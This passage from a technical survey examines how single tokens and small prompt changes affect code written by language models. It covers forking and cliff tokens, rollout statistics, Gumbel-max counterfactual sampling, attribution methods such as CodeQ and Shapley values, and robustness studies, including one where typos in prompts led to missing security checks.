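4. Run the original program and the new one on the same tests.

TokenScope has a branching view for exploring such alternatives, and AdaDec's lookahead tries them out for a few tokens.

The third step matters because later code depends on earlier code. In the earlier binary search, changing only `<` to `<=` and keeping `hi = mid` makes the loop run forever on many inputs. A model that continues from `<=` can write an update that fits it. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) describes an algorithm that swaps tokens in generated code and keeps everything after them. The paper shows that the resulting programs follow the model's own distribution if the later tokens don't depend on the swapped one, but later tokens usually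 do depend on an operator or a new variable name.

With greedy decoding, the third step produces one program. Suppose it is `return all(n % i for i in range(2, n // 2))`, which wrongly classifies 4 as prime because the range is empty. The original program passes and this one fails, but that doesn't show that `for` was the better choice, because the mistake is in the upper limit of the range and the model could have made it in a loop too. If a tool always decodes greedily, this program is exactly what it would have written after `return`, but a single program is weak evidence about `return` in general.

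A better test samples many continuations, called rollouts, from both branches. The original branch needs its own rollouts too, because the program that the model happened to write is only one of those that could have followed `for`. Suppose 15 of 20 rollouts pass the tests after `for` and 4 of 20 after `return`. The difference in pass rates, with its 95 per cent interval, is

$$0.75 - 0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20}} = 0.55 \pm 0.26$$

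The choice of token clearly matters here, although the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. If the counts were 12 and 9, the difference would be 0.15 ± 0.31, and we couldn't tell which branch was better. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.10 takes roughly 190 rollouts per branch when about half the programs pass.

A second measure of the effect compares the chance of success just before the token with the chance just after it. Before the model chose, the chance was 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.53. Writing `for` raised it to 0.75, a gain of 0.22. This is smaller than the first measure, 0.55, because the chance beforehand already included the 0.6 probability that the model would choose `for`. The two measures can differ far more when the model is nearly certain of a token.

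The effect of a token also depends on which property of the code one compares. If 15 of 20 rollouts passed in both branches, the choice of token would have no measurable effect on correctness, but it would still determine whether the function contains a loop.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure along whole texts. They hypothesized that replacing some individual tokens, which they call forking tokens, with a probable alternative greatly changes the outcome. They expected most tokens to affect only the wording.

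They first had the model write one answer, the base path, with greedy decoding. At every position, they took up to ten of the most probable tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The answers form an outcome distribution for each token at each position, such as 80 per cent answer A and 20 per cent answer B. They then averaged these distributions, weighted by the probability of each token, to get the outcome distribution for the position.

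The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its probability, even though more probable continuations are already sampled more often. If the analysis follows the formula, a few short or predictable continuations can outweigh the others, so the estimates effectively depend on fewer than 30 samples.

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in two ways. The first detects change points, where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly along the base path. They computed how far the distribution at each position was from the one at the start. A statistical model then divided the graph of these distances into straight segments and estimated the number and positions of the breaks. They counted a text as having a change point if this was at least nine times as probable as having none. This method can miss a shift from answer B to answer C, because the distributions before and after it may be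 equally far from the one at the start.

The second method, survival analysis, also covers alternatives the model did not take. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would move the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold distance. The survival rate is the chance of generating the whole text without drawing any of these tokens. If each of 40 positions had a 3 per cent chance of such a draw, the survival rate would be $0.97^{40}$, or about 0.30. The formula printed in the paper would give values close to 1, so the reported rates must come from a different calculation. With two possible outcomes, the paper's threshold corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points, so the choice between `for` and `return` above, with a difference of 55 points, would count as a fork.

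They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions for most of them:

| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
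| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA answer, the correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome for 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia" as the first name of an actress born on a certain date, and nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the token that changed the outcome was an opening bracket that introduced a detail irrelevant to the question. The most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened the bracket and $504 if it didn't, and both were wrong.

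Some change points are less interesting because the "fork" is just the final answer. In many LastLetter answers, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote it out. The two methods also locate forks differently. CoinFlip had no change points, yet its survival rate was only 0.20, and the number of change points did not correlate with the survival rate across all the texts. This can happen when a text follows a stable path but has many small chances of leaving it.

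#### Application to code

None of the seven tasks involves writing code. The closest application is Pivotal Token Search, a method in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) on Microsoft's language model. The method uses rollouts to find tokens that sharply change the probability of success. It then turns each one into a training example in which a token that raises the probability is preferred and one that lowers it is rejected. The report names a comprehensive test suite as the way to check success in coding.

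No one seems to have mapped the forking tokens in generated programs by running rollouts from every position and testing the results. The method would suit code well, because tests can replace the second language model that reads the answers. AdaDec and TokenRepair provide indirect evidence that the choice of a single token can matter. Both change a token and continue generating from there, and both turned some failing programs into working ones. But they kept whichever continuation scored best or passed the tests, and didn't measure how often programs succeed in each branch.

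### High entropy without a fork

Treating high-entropy tokens as forks would take much less compute than running the rollouts. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that this picks out positions where the candidates mean the same thing. In their example, the model divides its probability between "company" and "company's". The entropy is high, but the answer doesn't depend on which one it writes.

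In code, new variable names cause the same problem, and so does a choice between `x * x` and `x ** 2`. Rollouts are the only way to establish that such a choice is harmless, because a name can also affect the code that follows. For example, a model that has named a variable `max_value` is unlikely to store the minimum in it.

Pang and colleagues use entropy only to choose which tokens to replace. Their detector takes the five positions with the highest entropy in a response and replaces the token at each with the three most probable alternatives, one at a time. It generates ten continuations from each alternative at a temperature of 0.7. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative end in a different final answer from the original response.

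The paper applied the detector to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. The best-performing version's forks were often words that bear directly on this decision, such as "different" and "annual". In other versions, the forks were more often connecting words such as "but" and "because". The paper did not test the detector on code.

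The detector can report a fork where the token has no effect, because it compares the alternatives with a single original response and doesn't sample again from the original token. Suppose that 40 per cent of continuations end in a different answer from the original response, whichever token comes at this position. For each alternative, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least six of ten continuations differ, so with three alternatives, the chance of a false fork is 42 per cent. Both branches therefore need rollouts. Ten rollouts from the original token would reveal the problem, because about 40 per cent of them would also differ from the original response. A model that nearly always gives the same answer would cause few such errors.

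### A fork with low entropy

A low-entropy position can also affect whether a program works. Suppose the model gives `<` a probability of 0.94 and `<=` 0.06, and that nearly all programs with `<` fail while nearly all with `<=` pass. The entropy is only 0.23 nats, well below every threshold that AdaDec learned. Yet `<=` is probable enough to count as an alternative in Bigelow and colleagues' analysis, and choosing it changes the outcome almost completely. Pang and colleagues' detector would probably miss this fork because five positions with higher entropy would fill its list.

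Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probability of a token and the probability that it was a change point. The slight correlation was positive, so change points were, if anything, more common at tokens the model was sure of. This result needs some care, because there is a limit to how much a probable token can change the outcome. Let $q$ be the probability of the token the model chose, $s$ the chance of success after it, and $s'$ the average chance after the alternatives. The chance before the choice is $qs + (1-q)s'$, so the drop caused by choosing the token is

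$$qs + (1-q)s' - s = (1-q)(s'-s) \le 1-q$$

A token with a probability of 0.95 can lower the chance of success by at most 0.05, so a change point that falls on a very probable token may belong to a neighbouring one. For instance, the model may give "Mia" a low probability but "Sara" a very high one once it has written "Mia".

#### Cliff tokens

The same limit casts doubt on a more recent finding. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, studied seven open models with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They sampled 64 rollouts after every token of a solution and looked for sudden drops in the share of correct answers. A token is a cliff if the drop exceeds 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error:

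$$\hat{p}_{t-1} - \hat{p}_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{t-1}(1-\hat{p}_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{64}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_{t-1}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ are the shares of rollouts that succeed before and after the token. The drop must be at least 0.18 even in the most favourable case.

Many cliffs mark a real drop in the chance of a correct solution. Ko and colleagues took failed solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. With Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60 per cent of continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23 per cent from after it. Chance in sampling also contributes to cliffs. Tokens other than the model's most probable one made up at most 5 per cent of all tokens, but between 18 and 62 per cent of cliffs, depending on the model.

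Ko and colleagues also report "deterministic" cliffs, where the entropy was below 0.056 nats and the model chose the most probable token. These account for 48 per cent of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B and 9 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. An entropy that low means that the token had a probability above 0.99, so choosing it can't have lowered the chance of success by more than 0.01. Unless the rollouts drew from a flatter distribution than the recorded one, the drops of 0.18 or more must be sampling error rather than evidence of forks with low entropy.

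Errors of this size are likely when every token is tested. If the true chance of success stays at 0.5, about one token in 350 will pass the test for a cliff by accident. A solution of 1,000 tokens would then contain nearly three false cliffs. Ko and colleagues conclude that errors become more deterministic as models grow, but the trend might partly reflect longer solutions, or more solutions with a chance of success near 0.5.

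A near-certain token can still be decisive if replacing it would fix the program. If a model gives the wrong operator a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.02, writing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.02, because the model would almost always have failed anyway. Replacing it with the right one may raise the chance from 0 to nearly 1. The right operator hardly matters for predicting what the model will do, since the model picks it once in 50 attempts, but this is the token to change when repairing the program. Bigelow and colleagues' minimum of 5 per cent would exclude this replacement.

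### Keeping the same random draws

Rollouts show what tends to happen after `return`. Someone explaining one particular program may have a narrower question, which is whether it would have passed if the model had written `return` here and everything else had stayed the same, including the random draws that picked the later tokens.

Replacing a token and sampling the rest afresh is an intervention, whereas a counterfactual in the strict sense replaces the token but reuses the original random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress this conceptual distinction in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Tutorial slides from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, illustrate the problem with resampling using a fictional employee, a 28-year-old man who works as a software engineer. If "man" is changed to "woman" and the rest is sampled again, the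 new employee may be an engineer or a nurse. One new sample isn't enough to tell whether a change in occupation comes from the changed word or from a different random draw.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by making the draws explicit. At each step $t$, the sampler draws a random number $u_{t,v}$ for every token $v$ from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

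$$y_t = \arg\max_v \bigl[\log p_t(v) + u_{t,v}\bigr]$$

This rule, known as the Gumbel-max method, picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the text is no different from ordinary sampled text. But the randomness now comes from a list of numbers that one can store and reuse.

Take two candidate tokens with draws of 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows what happens when an earlier replacement changes their probabilities:

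| Probabilities | Total for the first token | Total for the second token | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02 | Second |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.22 + 0.2 = −0.02 | −1.61 + 0.9 = −0.71 | First |

The second token is chosen at first, although it is less probable, because its draw is larger. With the same draws, the first token is chosen once its probability exceeds about 0.67.

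Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, which is enough to recreate all the draws. Setting the same seed at the start wouldn't work, because the new run begins from a longer input and would use the draws at the wrong positions.

#### The assumption behind the answer

A model's probabilities alone don't determine which token it would have generated if the earlier code had been different, because samplers with identical token probabilities can still pick different tokens in that counterfactual. Suppose the probabilities of `for`, `return` and `if` are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampler picks `return`. After a change earlier in the code, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

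One kind of sampler gives each token a section of the range from 0 to 1, then draws a number in that range and picks the token whose section contains it. If the sections are in the order `for`, `return`, `if`, then `return` covers 0.4 to 0.7 before the change and 0.2 to 0.5 after it. Draws between 0.5 and 0.7 now give `if`, so two-thirds of the draws that gave `return` before the change would give a different token after it. If `return` comes first, it covers 0 to 0.3 both times, and those draws would all still give `return`. No amount of generated text could show which order the sampler used.

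Chatzi and colleagues make the answer identifiable by assuming a Gumbel-max sampler. This sampler is attractive because it has counterfactual stability: another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. Suppose token A, with probability $a$, won against token B, with probability $b$. Then $\log a + u_A > \log b + u_B$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the sampler's random draws. If the probabilities change to $a'$ and $b'$ with $a'/a \ge b'/b$, then $\log a$ has increased by at least as much as $\log b$, and A still wins with the same draws. For example, if A won at 0.6 against 0.4, it will also win at 0.7 against 0.3.

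The assumption is a fact about the tool if a developer builds this sampler in before the tool generates any code, but it is a choice when applied to code that already exists. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's objection that the right choice depends on the application and that stability can permit some counterfactuals it was meant to rule out. Top-k and top-p sampling also remove the guarantee of stability, because a token can drop out of the permitted set.

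When nobody saved the draws behind a text, Ravfogel and colleagues infer draws that would have produced it, a step they call hindsight sampling. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so this can give several counterfactuals, whereas stored draws give one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses inferred draws to control how closely newly generated student writing resembles a reference text.

#### What the experiments found

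Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh random draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence stayed the same and the captain again spotted the island she was looking for, but then the plot changed, and a sad ending became a happy one. The new name should have made no difference to the plot, but it changed the token probabilities enough to alter it.

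They also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 prompts from real conversations, once in the first half of each answer and once in the second. The rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the same draws than when they made fresh ones, for both models and across the sampling settings they tried. This result is expected from stability, so it mainly confirms that the method works as intended.

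A third experiment used the method to look for bias. The models generated descriptions of people, including their sex, occupation and income, and the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Comparing each man generated by Llama with his counterfactual as a woman showed that most would have had the same income or a lower one. The median incomes of the men and women Llama originally generated were identical, so they did not reveal this effect.

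None of these experiments involved code, and programs may be harder to compare in this way. Each random draw is tied to a position in the text, so if the replacement makes a line one token longer, every later draw applies to a different part of the program. The number that helped choose an operator may now help choose a variable name, so the two programs may differ for reasons unrelated to the replacement.

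Sharing draws, by continuing both branches with each set, could still make the comparison of pass rates slightly more precise. In the prime-number example, suppose that all four sets of draws that lead to a working program after `return` also do so after `for`. The difference is still 0.55, but the interval narrows from ± 0.26 to ± 0.22. There may be no gain if corresponding parts of the code soon fall at different positions in the two branches.

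### Limits of replacing tokens

An unlikely replacement creates a prefix that the model would hardly ever write. If someone forces `import` into the middle of an expression, the program will fail, but the failure is not evidence about the model's original choice. A strange prefix can also affect later predictions. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, joined two unrelated encyclopedia articles in mid-text. At the join, the predictions of Llama-3.2-3B shifted towards generally common words, then recovered as the second article continued. One odd token is a much smaller disturbance than a new article, so the effect should be weaker. Requiring replacements to have a minimum probability avoids the problem, but it can also exclude the correct operator when the model gives it a probability of only 2 per cent.

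The model may also make up for a bad token later. Of the 358 maths solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff, 32 per cent still reached the correct answer. In one by Qwen3-4B, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. A model writing code can't delete an earlier line, but it can compensate for it. If it starts a sum with `total = 1` by mistake, it can end with `return total - 1`. Rollouts to the end of the program include such repairs, whereas a lookahead of five tokens would usually miss them.

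A drop in the chance of success doesn't have to coincide with the mistake either. In the same solution, neither cliff was at the number that Qwen3-4B calculated wrongly. In code, therefore, a forking token may come before the bug, like the valid `if` that began the faulty recursive function in the drift-point study.

The main practical obstacle is cost, which grows with the number of positions, alternatives and rollouts, and with the length of each rollout. Take a function of 100 tokens, with the original token and two alternatives at each position, and 20 rollouts from each. On average, half the function remains to be written, so the model has to generate

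$$100 \times 3 \times 20 \times 50 = 300{,}000$$

tokens, and the tests have to run on 6,000 programs. For a function of 400 tokens, the number of tokens is 16 times as large. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each text they analysed, at a cost of about two dollars. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors for 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution.

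More comparisons also produce more false forks. The 100-token function requires 200 comparisons between an alternative and the original. Even if none of the tokens mattered, about ten of the differences would fall outside their 95 per cent margins by chance. Researchers would need stronger evidence for each fork, or would have to repeat the promising comparisons with new rollouts.

Several shortcuts reduce the amount of sampling. Bigelow and colleagues found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 samples per token as with 30. Pang and colleagues' detector starts only from the five positions with the highest entropy, so it needs just 150 continuations per response but misses forks elsewhere. Pivotal Token Search uses a binary search to narrow down where the chance of success changes. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, this is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only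 if the chance of success nearly always moves in one direction. If one token lowers the chance and a later one restores it, the search may find no difference between the two ends of a segment and miss both tokens.

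## Which parts of the prompt does the code depend on?

To test directly whether a docstring mattered, you can change it and run the model again. This alters only the text the model reads, whereas knockouts and ablations alter the network itself. Researchers delete tokens, replace them with plausible alternatives, or look for the smallest set of tokens that still produces the same prediction.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that "returns the items in ascending order", and the model writes `return sorted(items)`. Deleting "ascending" would probably leave the code unchanged, which would show that the code didn't need the word, because ascending order is the default reading. But replacing it with "descending" would probably make the model add `reverse=True`. A search for a sufficient set might return just "items" and "order", if these are enough to make `sorted` the most probable choice.

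All three tests work less well when the prompt repeats information. If the function is also called `sort_ascending`, changing only the docstring or only the name may have no effect. A sufficient set would probably contain just one of the two, without showing that the other would have worked as well.

Deletion can also leave text unlike anything in the training data. What remains may be normal English, such as "Returns the items in order", but deleting `lo` from `while lo < hi:` leaves `while < hi:`, which no working program contains. If the model's output then changes, the cause may be the missing information about `lo` or the model's erratic behavior on broken code.

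### Small plausible replacements

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) presents a search for replacements that leave the code looking natural. The models it studied were BERT-like classifiers at Facebook, not code generators. They read a proposed code change and predicted, for example, whether it would make the software slower. In one example, a change calls the general function `genHandle` where the old code called an optimised one, and the classifier predicts a slowdown. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` flips the prediction, so the developer knows to look at this call first.

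The search works as follows:

1. Hide one token and let a masked language model, which fills gaps using the text on both sides, suggest replacements.
2. Insert each suggestion and run the classifier. If the prediction flips, save the replacement as an explanation.
3. If no suggestion flips the prediction, keep the token as a candidate for a larger set.
4. Take the most promising candidate set, add one more token, hide all the tokens in the set and repeat.

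The search replaces every occurrence of a name at once because engineers were confused when a class had a new name in one place and the old name elsewhere. It usually finds small explanations, but it can miss the smallest one because it extends only the most promising set.

A nonsensical replacement, such as `await 5` for the value a function returns, might also flip the prediction, but that would reveal a weakness of the classifier on strange input, not what its original prediction depended on. Cito and colleagues also require that the correct answer changes along with the prediction. Otherwise the edit is an adversarial example, which flips the prediction without changing anything relevant. The search has no access to the correct answer, so it can't check this condition and relies on the classifier being accurate for natural code.

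They compared their search, which replaces tokens, with a method that removes them, using 11 code changes for which experts had written down their reasons. An explanation won if it overlapped with the expert's reason and was shorter than the other method's. Replacement won or tied in 10 cases and removal in 2. Removal found no explanation for four of the changes. However, the researchers had started with 30 changes and left out those for which their own search found no explanation of at most five tokens, so the sample favours replacement. Overlap with experts' reasons also measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

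Using this search on a model that writes code requires a definition of a flip. A classifier gives a single answer, but almost any edit to a prompt can alter some token in a generated function. A flip could mean that the next token changes, that the program no longer passes its tests, or that it no longer calls `sorted`. Checking either of the last two requires generating a whole program for every candidate replacement. Even with classifiers, the search took 30 seconds to 10 minutes per code change.

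### The smallest sufficient set

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, present CodeQ, which looks for the few earlier tokens that are enough for a model to predict a given token $w$. It starts with an empty context. At each step, it adds the token $j$ that makes $w$ most probable together with the set $r_k$ chosen so far:

$$r_{k+1} = r_k \cup \Bigl\{\arg\max_j P\bigl(w \mid r_k \cup \{j\}\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

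The method stops when the set of tokens is enough to preserve the model's prediction. In one example, the set for the keyword `else` consists of "Python", `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`. It is clear why `if` helps to predict `else`, but less clear what `context` contributes.

The result isn't always the smallest set. Suppose token A alone gives $w$ a probability of 0.3, B and C alone give it 0.05 each, and B and C together give it 0.9. The search takes A first, so it can never return B and C on their own.

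Seven scattered tokens are even less like ordinary code than a line with one token missing. Khati and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their main model, codeparrot-small, on Python code with tokens randomly removed. This prepares the model for fragments, but the explanations describe the fine-tuned model and may not hold for the original. Codeparrot-small is also very small by current standards, with 110 million parameters.

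#### Does grouping improve the explanation?

CodeQ sorts the chosen tokens into programming categories, such as loops, punctuation and identifiers, and adds up the results over thousands of generated sequences. Khati and colleagues argue that this turns noisy data into a clear signal because it cuts the entropy of the explanations by more than half. The reduction exceeded half on only two of their four sets of prompts (46.4, 52.2, 52.2 and 49.9 per cent).

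A lower entropy after grouping doesn't show that the explanation is better. Any grouping removes the entropy within the groups, so random categories would lower the total too. A single category for everything would reduce it to zero and explain nothing. Beating random categories at another task, such as predicting which tokens matter in new prompts, would be better evidence.

The published values also don't fit the method's description. After grouping, the entropy is about 9.9 bits, but a distribution over the 30 categories in the paper's table can have at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. Even a distribution over pairs of categories could have at most 9.8 bits. Before grouping, the highest value is 20.9 bits, which would require nearly two million different tokens, far more than a model's vocabulary contains. The calculation must have used something other than the distributions the paper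 defines.

#### Indentation and loops

Khati and colleagues also conclude that codeparrot-small relies more on shallow syntactic cues, such as indentation, than on the program's logic. The table shows some results for prompts that contain part of a function. The count is the average number of times per run that a category's tokens were part of a sufficient set. The last column is the median probability that CodeQ recorded for these tokens.

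| Category | Count | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |

The model may well rely on layout, but the counts don't establish this, even though they differ enormously between categories. Punctuation is on nearly every line of a program, while many functions have no loop at all, so showing a preference would require dividing each count by how often its category occurs in the prompts. The probabilities are higher for loops and conditionals than for structure and punctuation, which points slightly the other way.

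In a survey of 37 people, participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for the model's output. For code completion, the overlap between their sets and CodeQ's was 0.074 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. Two sets of seven tokens with one in common would score about the same.

### Dividing the credit between tokens

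Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, handle repeated information better than deleting one token at a time. They average a token's effect over all the orders in which one could add the tokens to an empty prompt. Suppose that `sorted` has a probability of 0.1 with neither the docstring nor the function name, and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting just one of them leaves the probability at 0.9. In the Shapley calculation, whichever is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.4.

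Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ tokens requires $2^n$ versions of the prompt, so in practice programs use a sample of them. According to Khati and colleagues, the common approximation KernelSHAP needs about 3,048 model evaluations to explain one prediction from 500 tokens. They rejected it partly because it needs so many. However, CodeQ's own search would need about 3,500 evaluations to find a set of seven among 500 tokens, although on much shorter inputs. Shapley methods that delete tokens also have to run the model on many unnatural fragments.

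Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid these fragments by averaging over possible replacements. They compare the probability of the response $r$ under the actual prompt $p$ with its average probability when any token $v$ could take the place of the token in question:

$$A = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)\,P(r \mid p \text{ with } v)}$$

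The average weights each replacement by the probability the model gives it, so replacements that don't fit the rest of the prompt have little effect. Suppose only "ascending" and "descending" fit, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the response has a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.05 after the second. The average is 0.575, so "ascending" scores $\log(0.8/0.575) \approx 0.33$. If the prompt had contained "descending" instead, and the matching response had a probability of 0.8 after "descending" and 0.05 after "ascending", the score would be 1.07, because "descending" is harder to guess from the rest of the prompt.

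The score cannot exceed $-\log P(\text{token} \mid \text{rest})$, because the average includes the actual token. A word with a probability of 0.99 given the rest of the prompt therefore scores at most 0.01, even if replacing it with its opposite would reverse what the code does. The score measures how much the word adds to the rest of the prompt.

The formula takes a lot of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt would require 3.2 million versions. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short English prompts, none of which asked for code, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

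### Newlines and exceptions

Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, deleted and substituted parts of the prompt for models that complete Java tests. A model reads the beginning of a test, the method under test and its documentation, then must decide whether the test should expect an exception (Java's way of signalling an error) or check an ordinary result. The models might rely on the documentation's `@throws` clause, which is often present and describes when the method throws an exception.

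Removing these clauses had almost no effect, lowering accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points in samples that contained one. Deletion is a fair test here because plenty of Java documentation lacks the clause and the remaining text is natural. But the models may have found the same information elsewhere, such as in a `throw` statement in the method. The accuracy figures also cover only tests that should expect an exception, so a model that always predicted one would score 100 per cent.

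For two of the models, Hossain and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each input by a gradient measure. Starting from the top, they replaced tokens one at a time with a generic placeholder until the prediction flipped, and recorded the last token replaced. The table gives the results on their main set of machine-generated tests.

| | CodeParrot-110M, input layer | CodeParrot-110M, layer 6 | CodeLlama-7B, layer 16 |
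|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flipped | 77.4% | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Median number of tokens replaced | 11 | 4 | 198 |
| Flips at a structural token | 83.3% | 97.8% | 23.4% |

The 83 per cent for structural tokens, which include line breaks, tabs, brackets and punctuation, applies to one small model, with the tokens ranked at its input layer. Line breaks alone account for 43 per cent of the flips in that column and 82 per cent in the next. CodeLlama's predictions flipped only after the researchers had replaced about 90 per cent of the eligible tokens, so we can learn little from those flips about any single token.

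Hossain and colleagues conclude that the small model relies on recurring patterns of layout. That is plausible, but the last token replaced before a prediction flips may not be the one that mattered most. At the input layer, a typical flip came after ten other replacements. The study also doesn't report what share of all tokens are structural, and that share could be high in code. Finally, replacing a line break with a placeholder produces text that is very rare in the model's training data, so the predictions may flip because the input is broken.

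### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A fairer test of layout is to change it in ways that Java and Python permit. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) does this with 24 rewrite rules. Six change the style of names, such as `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and 18 insert optional spaces. The rewrites don't change what the program does, but they change how the tokenizer splits it. In one example, the tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but adding a space after the dot makes `factorial` a single token. A model that had translated the program incorrectly translated it correctly once the space was added.

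The study tested nine models, from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on fixing, summarising and translating code. When a naming rule changed an input, the output went from correct to incorrect or the reverse in an average of 9.3 per cent of cases. For spacing rules, the average was 8.3 per cent. Even for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the best model in the test, an average of 6.1 per cent of outputs changed in this way.

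Gains and losses largely cancelled out, so no rule changed accuracy, averaged over the models, by more than 2.9 percentage points. A benchmark score can therefore stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Accuracy fell most for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Java, from 43.2 to 34.9 per cent, when a rule added spaces after operators throughout the code.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to tokenisation. In support, outputs flipped more often when the rewrite changed how the tokenizer split names. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B under the naming rules, 10.6 per cent flipped when the split changed and 6.6 per cent when it didn't. But the rewrites also make the code look unusual. In Java code on GitHub, an empty pair of brackets with a space inside is about 700 times rarer than one without. A name's style also carries information, because programmers normally reserve names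 like `SortedList` for classes. The experiment shows that outputs depend on details that don't affect what the program does, but it can't fully separate the effect of tokenisation from that of unfamiliar style.

### One wrong character in the prompt

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested how small changes to the prompt affect generated code. It used CWEval, a benchmark with separate tests for whether a program works and whether it is secure. For every token in a prompt, it made 18 random mutations: six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. CodeLlama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B then wrote a program for each version at temperature 0.

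In one task, the function has to unpack an archive into a given folder. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checks that no file ends up outside the folder. When a mutation changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the prompt, the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Mutations did more harm than good overall, but some made a broken or insecure program work safely. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three models.

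The study's charts show the share of tasks in which at least ten mutations changed the result. This is a low threshold. A Python prompt for DeepSeek-Coder has about 118 tokens and therefore over 2,100 mutations, so ten is less than half a per cent of them. Many Python tasks were affected, but only a small share of the mutations in each changed the result. Fewer tasks were affected in Go, but a larger share of the mutations in those tasks changed the result.

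Numerical noise explains little of this, since three runs of each original prompt gave differing results in only 2 of 324 cases. Sternfeld and colleagues also repeated the experiment at a temperature of 0.8 with ten programs per prompt. For every model and language, some mutations still changed the pass rate significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. So at least some mutations change how likely the model is to write a working or secure program, rather than only changing which token a greedy run picks when two are nearly tied.

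Sternfeld and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it writes any code, to predict whether the program would work and be secure. The average AUROC was 0.75 for flaws such as missing input checks and 0.67 for flaws such as a weak encryption setting. They suggest that the model determines a function's overall structure early and individual settings only when it reaches them. They sorted the flaws into these two groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the difference needs confirmation on new tasks.

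A flip doesn't necessarily mean that the code depends on the mutated word. In most positions where any mutation had an effect, only a few of the 18 mutations did. Suppose one change to "otherwise," removes a security check, but most other changes to the word leave the check in place. The program is then sensitive to that typo, and highlighting the word as the reason for the check would be misleading.

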